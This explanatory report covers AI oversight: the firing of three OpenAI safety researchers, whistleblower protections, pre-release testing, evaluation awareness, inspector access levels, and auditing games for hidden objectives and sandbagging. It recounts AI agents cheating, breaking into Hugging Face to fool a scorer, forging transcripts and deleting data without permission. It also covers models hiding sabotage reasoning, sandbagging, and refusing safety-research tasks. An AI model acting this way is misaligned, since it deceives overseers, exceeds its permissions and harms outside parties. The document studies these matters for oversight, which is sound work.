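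On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started a leak investigation. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, around the start of October, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving the site confidential information, and the three say they never shared any outside the company.

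Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. She had also signed the open letter calling for slower AI development.

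OpenAI's research leaders replied in a 9 October post, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal but that using it wasn't the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

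The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages would look suspicious to any investigator, though Korbak says they are standard security practice in Silicon Valley. It is normal for OpenAI to be reluctant to discuss employees in public, but that doesn't explain why it wouldn't give its reasons to the employees themselves, as Balesni invited it to do. OpenAI's lawyers may have advised against putting anything in writing, but then an employee would have received the same answer whether or not they were guilty.

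The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

The effect on other staff may last longer. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he is a party to the dispute. Even so, an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the easiest precaution is to tell METR less. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to say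 by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

The researchers would struggle to base a claim on SB 53. METR and Greenblatt aren't on its list of people to whom employees can report with protection, so OpenAI could lawfully punish the researchers for messaging them if doing so broke a valid company rule. Balesni's conversations with the board member and the executive are more likely to be protected, but he would have to show that he was reporting a specific danger and not only proposing a policy for the industry. Korbak's complaints about METR's access have the same weakness. The phone checks may also have been lawful. California generally bars employers from demanding to see personal messages, except when investigating suspected misconduct.

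### Are the confidentiality rules reasonable?

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. A description of how a model works can save a competitor months of research, and METR works inside more than one company. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. An employer can't let each employee decide which secrets are safe to share, and it needs records of who said what if something leaks. It therefore seems reasonable to require that employees use an approved channel when they talk to evaluators.

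But the employer can usually read the approved channel. If Korbak wanted to warn METR that it was missing important records, he would have had to do it in front of the managers who were limiting its access. Companies could reduce this problem by making rules about what information staff may share, rather than whether they may make contact. According to the Hindustan Times report, Anthropic told its staff in October that they should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Employees can follow that rule without guessing what is allowed. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers asked for a similarly clear statement of how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

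The secrecy argument is also weaker because OpenAI was less strict inside the company. Former employees told NDTV's source that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, and that managers had heard complaints about security for years. Restricting what staff tell METR does little to reduce the risk from that internal access.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California has since legislated for a version of the first two channels. Even where staff are allowed to talk freely to an evaluator, the evaluator may need the company's attestation before it can publish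 what they said.

### Talking to the press

SB 53 doesn't list journalists as recipients of protected reports, and an employer can usually punish an employee who gives trade secrets to a journalist. The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The employee has to judge whether her case qualifies, and if she is wrong she may lose her protection.

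People talk to reporters anyway because it can work when other routes have failed. The public learned from the New York Times about the two OpenAI employees' ignored emails. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the October letter.

### Who reveals corporate fraud?

Research on ordinary companies suggests that employees are among the best sources of information about wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases not revealed by the company's own management or board, employees revealed 17%, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Others revealed the rest,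 including financial analysts and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

No single group found most of the frauds, and employees found more than the auditors, whose job was to examine the accounts. The auditors' one-tenth share doesn't predict how many problems AI evaluators will find at AI companies, because the sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that the auditors deterred. Fraud also has a legal definition and often leaves false accounts behind, whereas a safety researcher may have to persuade people that an ambiguous transcript is evidence of danger. The comparison is most useful when a developer lies about its safety tests, because an employee could recognise the lie as easily as a bookkeeper recognises a false invoice.

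In the same study, 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Money made employees more willing to take that risk. In healthcare, where a federal law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from fraud, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers AI researchers no such reward.

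## How do outside inspectors examine a model's behaviour?

An outside inspector can't count on an employee coming forward, so she has to learn much of what she knows about a model by observing its behaviour. She can test the model before it is released. After an incident, she can use the records to work out what it did and why, which is called behavioural forensics.

### Testing a model before release

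A test needs a claim that the results could contradict. "This model is safe" is too vague, so inspectors choose a narrower claim, usually about what a model can do or what it tends to do. In June 2026, METR tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. It concentrated on ability because it thought that current models were still limited more by what they could do than by good intentions. The UK AI Security Institute has tested for a tendency. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models from Anthropic and OpenAI the role of research assistant inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of AI safety research. A single success proves an ability, but testing for a tendency takes many runs because the inspector needs to find out how often the behaviour occurs.

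Next she builds scenarios. The institute assembled each of its scenarios from four choices:

- the purpose of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves
- the job, such as summarising experiments or writing training data
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

The researchers changed one of these at a time to see which affected behaviour. They ran the scenarios with Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the user and makes up the output of any software the tested model calls. Without much guidance, the second model tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So the researchers inspected the traffic between Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and Anthropic's servers to work out how the assistant is structured, then built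 an imitation for the tests.

If the claim concerns a dangerous skill, the inspector also has to get the model's best performance out of it. She gives it good tools and plenty of time, tries different prompts, and asks the developer for a version without safeguards, since a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, testers compared the model with PhD-level experts on knowledge questions and gave it longer tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. SecureBio's scientists also personally questioned a version without guardrails. But a poor score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, because better prompts or longer runs might have improved it. OpenAI acknowledges this about its own tests in the GPT-5.6 system card.

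The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes did this to prevent anyone from removing the ability it was hiding.

Inspectors then have to read the transcripts, and their decisions about how to score them can greatly change the result. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks of different lengths to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, counting it as success gave over 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (95% confidence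 interval 13 to 11,400). METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That conclusion seems reasonable, but the test METR had planned contributed little to it.

The UK institute used an AI grader to look for sabotage, and the grader flagged a few runs. Staff read some of these and found only false alarms, mostly runs where the model had a sensible reason for doing a task in a less than ideal way. It's harder to know how much sabotage the grader missed, because the staff had no confirmed cases to calibrate it on.

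Two of the Claude models also refused many of the tasks, often because they objected to the purpose of the research or to helping with their own training. One of them, Sonnet 4.5, also refused to help the institute format its scenario descriptions. A refusal may be honest, but a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so these runs add little evidence about whether the models would sabotage the work.

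Finally, the inspector reports what she found and under which conditions. METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. METR also warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. In its system card, OpenAI summarises METR's work and attributes the cheating to better instruction following and greater persistence. METR had not offered that explanation, but anyone who reads only the system card could easily assume that it had.

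### How much does a clean result prove?

If a model never misbehaves in 300 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour may still be above zero. If it misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 300 runs without misbehaviour, the upper bound is therefore about 1%.

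An incident rate of 1% isn't very reassuring for a popular product. If people gave the model a million tasks a day, there would be 10,000 incidents.

The test will usually miss rarer behaviour. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing it in 300 runs is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%. An inspector needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, but a model that handles a million tasks a day would do it about 100 times a day. She can probably run 30,000 short conversations, but not 30,000 tasks that each take an agent several days, and much of the worrying behaviour of 2026 occurred in long tasks.

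The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. An inspector who repeats one scenario three hundred times learns mostly about that scenario. In Petri, the model that plays the user can return to an earlier point and try again if the tested model refuses or becomes suspicious, so one run may contain several versions of the same conversation. Souly and colleagues counted results in three ways (the last version, any version, and the average over all of them) because the three counts can differ. Agents can also influence one another. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents joined in after reading each other's messages, and an inspector who tested them one at a time might never have seen this behaviour.

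Inspectors can observe rare behaviour in fewer runs by starting the model when that behaviour is already under way. The UK institute put GPT-5.6 Sol into situations where sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would continue. According to OpenAI's system card, the model continued in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those it reasoned about the sabotage privately without telling the user. The institute had found no confirmed sabotage when the model started from scratch. But inspectors can't work out a rate for ordinary work from the 1% without also knowing how often sabotage would begin.

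### When the model recognises the test

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Only about 30 of 300 clean runs then show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises every test, even 30,000 clean runs put no limit on what it does in real use. The inspector usually doesn't know which case applies.

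The simplest way to check whether a model suspects it is being tested is to count how often it mentions the possibility. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did so in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering and in 27% when it didn't. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17% and 13%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read GPT-5's chain of thought, so its result isn't comparable. The models often raised the possibility of a test and then treated the task as real, so these rates don't measure how often awareness changed their behaviour.

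A model may also notice a test and not mention it, so the researchers asked directly. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from the institute's own everyday use of Claude Code, and asked which was the test. On ordinary coding tasks the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance, so the institute's imitation of Claude Code was realistic. But the models could pick out the sabotage scenarios, because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that some of this is unavoidable, and that a model given such a sensitive task for real might well suspect a test too, so the earlier result would still be a fair guide to its behaviour. That is a good argument as long as the real task gives the model no better evidence that it is real than the test did.

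By the summer of 2026 the evidence had become harder to interpret. Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly working against the developer's intentions). Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that the new model mentioned suspicions of being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. This makes Apollo's result more trustworthy if the model had become worse at recognising tests, but less trustworthy if it had only stopped writing its suspicions down.

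The evidence doesn't support the news site Forkast's conclusion that the model had learned to hide its awareness. OpenAI measured how well its models can control their chain of thought when a user asks them to, for instance by avoiding certain words. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. A model with so little control probably isn't deliberately hiding its thoughts on a large scale. Training could still have made remarks about its awareness rarer without the model deliberately suppressing them.

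Other tests of the same model gave different impressions. The UK institute found awareness in 3.2% of its ordinary sabotage runs and in 9% of those where sabotage had already begun. OpenAI measured a broader category it calls metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model, and found slightly more of it than in GPT-5.5. Forkast reports that when the model tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it completely misjudged what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of samples. A wrong guess can also spoil the result, because the model adapts its behaviour to a different test from the one it was given.

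### Tests modelled on real use

Inspectors have responded mainly by making their tests more like real work. OpenAI takes the opening of a real session in which its staff used a coding agent and has the new model continue it, while another model simulates the software the new model would have used. To check the realism, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Metagaming almost disappeared in these tests.

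In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. A test that predicts what happens in real use is much more useful than one that only looks realistic, and few of the alternatives have this kind of evidence. Inspectors who lack a developer's sessions can use their own, as the UK institute did with its staff's coding sessions. These are a reasonable substitute when testing ordinary tasks, but neither source contains many examples of the rare, high-stakes situations that matter most.

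Inspectors can also discount runs in which the model appears to have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI suggests treating such a test as if the model had already seen the questions in training. This method relies on the model writing down its suspicions, but an inspector with access to the weights can look for them in its internal activity instead.

METR drew a more radical conclusion in June, writing that no ordinary test before release could show whether models were simply getting better at evading the developer's monitoring, because checking this takes deep access to internal systems. In October, according to METR's list of publications, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The idea is that an inspector who can't be sure a model will behave outside the test can at least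 check whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

### What an investigation should find out

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a note on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They should also find out how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

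METR also wants investigators to look for the cause of the behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether it appeared suddenly, and to assess whether the developer's planned remedy would work. This requires deep access, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It suggests that a narrower investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

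METR had a chance to try the narrower kind almost immediately. On 29 July it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six came from METR's note, and OpenAI added one about whether the test's design had contributed to the attack. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, or how training had produced the behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

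Hugging Face detected the attack, cut the intruders off on 13 July and made the incident public on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had received a warning of a sort on 4 July, when agents overloaded one of its internal systems. Its security staff investigated and paused some tests. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents that would attack Hugging Face began work that evening.

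Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their investigation at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

An investigation begins with preserving records before anyone can alter or delete them. OpenAI did not copy the agents' messages to each other until 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages, so they could have edited some. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

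The investigators also had to make sure they had the right records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection was useful for studying the attackers but could leave out agents that refused or did something else. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts (some duplicates) of agents that had been in contact with the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and estimated from this that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

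The investigators could reconstruct the sequence of events from about 1,300 transcripts and the raw chains of thought. OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved in the intended way, but the agents weren't told this. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July they began to use an improvised message board. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet, and the attack started early the next morning. About 700 agents took part. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A large share of them stopped abruptly early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

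The chain of thought was most useful for judging intent. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated. One reasoned, "[E]xternal infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and carried on. Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. An automated search of the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

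### Why did they do it?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into another company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test, as early public accounts had described. The best evidence is that they hardly needed the answers. In his own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had developed a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had used a forbidden method, so they looked for a way to fool it. Their belief was reasonable, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes an AI judge that checks the method in ExploitGym. As far as the investigators could tell, though, OpenAI wasn't using one in these runs.

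The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining passwords or shared computing resources | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
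| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart and they had no time to check the classification carefully. It seems safe to conclude that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer, but less safe to say that it was the main motive for most.

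Investigators could settle more of this by rerunning the exercises in a sealed copy of the environment. They could give one group of agents a full description of the scorer. Most of that group should leave Hugging Face alone if the original agents attacked it to learn about the scorer, but would still have a reason to break in if the aim was to find solutions. A second group could get only solvable exercises, to show how much the impossible ones contributed to the attack. A third could work without messages from other agents. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated a request from another agent as an instruction.

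Wijk and colleagues could do none of this with the model that had helped break into another company. OpenAI had understandably deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore had to infer motives from what the agents had written, and couldn't test whether the stated reasons caused the behaviour.

Agents had tampered with about 7% of the transcripts, so that the recorded actions didn't match what the agents had done. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

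Most of the transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless label, without making clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts were lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

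They also didn't examine what happened after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

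## What can an inspector establish with each level of access?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had extensive records but could not run the main model. Most outside evaluators, by contrast, can run a model as often as their deadline allows but know little about how the developer made it. Readers therefore need to know what access the developer gave an inspector in order to interpret her conclusions.

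### The ladder

Levels of access range from what any customer has to what normally only employees see. The lowest level is the released product. The next level is a version with the safeguards off. The developer supplies a model without the training that makes it refuse, switches off the filters that screen requests and answers, and shows the inspector the raw chain of thought.

Fine-tuning means giving the model a little extra training on examples the inspector chooses. With access to the weights, she can watch the model's internal activity as it answers, and alter that activity to see what changes. Checkpoints and training data help her find out how the model came to behave as it does. She can learn about the company from internal records and interviews.

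| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | Users can get this harmful answer from the product | The underlying model lacks a dangerous skill | Bad publicity, since customers already have this access |
| Queries with safeguards off and the chain of thought visible | The model can do this dangerous task when nothing makes it refuse | The model has no hidden objective | Someone misuses the unguarded model or copies its reasoning |
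| Fine-tuning | The model has an ability that prompting didn't bring out | The model was hiding that ability on purpose | A method for removing the safeguards leaks |
| Weights and internal activity | Changing this internal signal changes that behaviour | The model will never misbehave | Someone steals or reconstructs the model |
| Checkpoints and training data | The behaviour appeared at this stage, and these examples may have taught it | The company handled the problem properly | Competitors learn how the company selects its data and trains its models |
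| Internal records and interviews | The company's published account matches the evidence it holds | The records are complete and the model is safe | Trade secrets leak, and staff lose time to answering questions |

An inspector can have one level of access without having all the levels below it. She may read a company's internal reports, for example, without having access to the model's weights. Each kind of access can also make another more useful. If she knows what the developer has already tested, she can use her queries to test something else.

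*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds time as a separate dimension of access. Evaluators who have three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An inspector who has a model's weights for four days might well learn less than one who can only query the model for two months.

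Charnock and colleagues also define three access levels, from queries with minimal information to full internal access with comprehensive information. They propose these levels because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The access levels are different from AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give.

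Giving an inspector access poses risks to the developer. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its architecture. But the developer can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and running the inspector's analysis there, so that the inspector can study the weights but not copy them.

### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send queries and read a summary document.

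Their main argument is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. She will tend to miss backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger) and unusual prompts that defeat the safeguards. However many harmless answers she collects, she can't rule out a fault without further assumptions about the model.

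An inspector who can only query a system also can't tell which part of it produced a response. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a weapon because the model was trained to refuse, because the model lacks the information, or because a separate filter intercepted the question. These cases look the same to the user, but the danger differs greatly if somebody steals the weights and runs the model without the filter. And a developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without correcting the underlying fault.

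Access to the weights lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. She can calculate gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or to the model's internal activity would affect the result, and use them to guide her search. She can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political opinions. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect answers and see whether they flatter. With the weights, she can check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart from that activity, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to their politics. However, a poor classifier could fail to tell them apart even if the activity did differ.

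Finally, they want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, training data, documents and internal test results. With these, an auditor can find a shortcut the developer took or an attempted repair that didn't work, and can ask why the company made a particular choice and whether it acted on its own test results.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five categories: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and "meta" access to things such as training data and checkpoints. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to find out which access each kind of work needed. Sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations at the time. But researchers often couldn't explain their results because they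 didn't know how the developer had trained the model.

The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would be very valuable for evaluations if it matured, but they disagreed about whether it will mature.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query (black-box) access is the minimum for an informative audit and has advantages of its own. The auditor observes what the actual system does, can use the same method on any model, and is less likely to leak anything valuable. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, who never proposed that auditors stop sending queries. An inspector who studied the weights without running the product couldn't say much about what its customers will encounter.

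### Looking for a planted objective

Inspection methods are hard to compare on an ordinary model because nobody knows which faults it has. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask inspectors who don't know what it is to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. They invented a set of flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained a language model on fake documents describing these flaws. The model learned to give answers that reward models would score highly wherever it could, and further training taught it not to reveal this.

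Four teams then investigated without knowing the objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams probed the model's behaviour, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity down into features that people can often recognise. Lamerton and Roger report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that asking the model directly didn't work under realistic conditions.

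This supports Casper and colleagues, but the winning teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. A team with only the data might have succeeded too, since finding thousands of fake documents about chocolate would be a strong clue. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found it unsurprising that auditors could catch a behaviour so broad, odd and easy to trigger, especially with the training data, and thought this was weak evidence that they could catch subtler or rarer faults.

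### Models that underperform on purpose

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, in which inspectors could lose by accusing a benign model as well as by missing one that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team of inspectors had to decide which were sandbagging. Two of the models would underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them strange habits to mislead the inspectors.

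In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three benign models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes.

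The internal activity was more informative than the transcripts. The blue team's probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern associated with deception, correctly pointed to one sandbagger. But they also gave false alarms on benign models, partly because of harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had no reliable way to decide which of the conflicting evidence to trust.

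In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored every sandbagging model's full performance, and the blue team identified the one it had missed. But it classified only two of the five correctly, because the same training sometimes improved benign models too. An inspector who sees a score rise after fine-tuning can't easily tell whether the model was hiding an ability or gained it from the training.

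For many purposes, an inspector doesn't need to know why a model scored lower before fine-tuning. If she wants to know whether the model can help somebody build a weapon, the score after fine-tuning is the one that matters. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even though it is a poor way to detect sandbagging.

However, the method worked only when the example came from the test on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tasks didn't work. An inspector can easily supply a correct answer to an exam question, but not to a research problem that no human has solved. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms strategically. The results cover only ten models, including those from a trial game, and one blue team, which is too few to work out a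 general detection rate.

### When more access didn't help

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI investigator so they could repeat the game. Their benchmark has 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents about the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

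The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was inspecting. The researchers gave it one extra tool at a time, let it make ten guesses at the end, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools didn't use the model's internals. The most successful one gave the model the start of a text, without the usual chat format, and let it continue. With a varied set of openings written by a second AI model, the investigator's success rate rose to 58%. Another tool, which asked the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, had a success rate of 53.2%. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to test.

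White-box tools helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it slightly. With one tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the success rate fell to 22.3% overall. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating those faults.

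A tool may produce useful evidence that the investigator then doesn't use well, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". For instance, sparse autoencoders revealed features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles. Sometimes the investigator didn't use a tool at all, as happened with text completion in two thirds of the runs where it had to write its own openings.

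Inspectors may still need the weights. The investigator was a small model, and the researchers expect that the gap may narrow as investigators improve. The best black-box tools also required more access than a normal chat product offers, since an ordinary customer can't remove the chat format or make the model speak as the user. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved success by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even with full access to a model's internals, an inspector could learn nothing new if she has no good method for using it.

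Inspection has worked better in these tests with access to training data. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, when the acts would benefit one particular politician. The three main models did so about 70% of the time in conversations that met this condition, and almost never in others.

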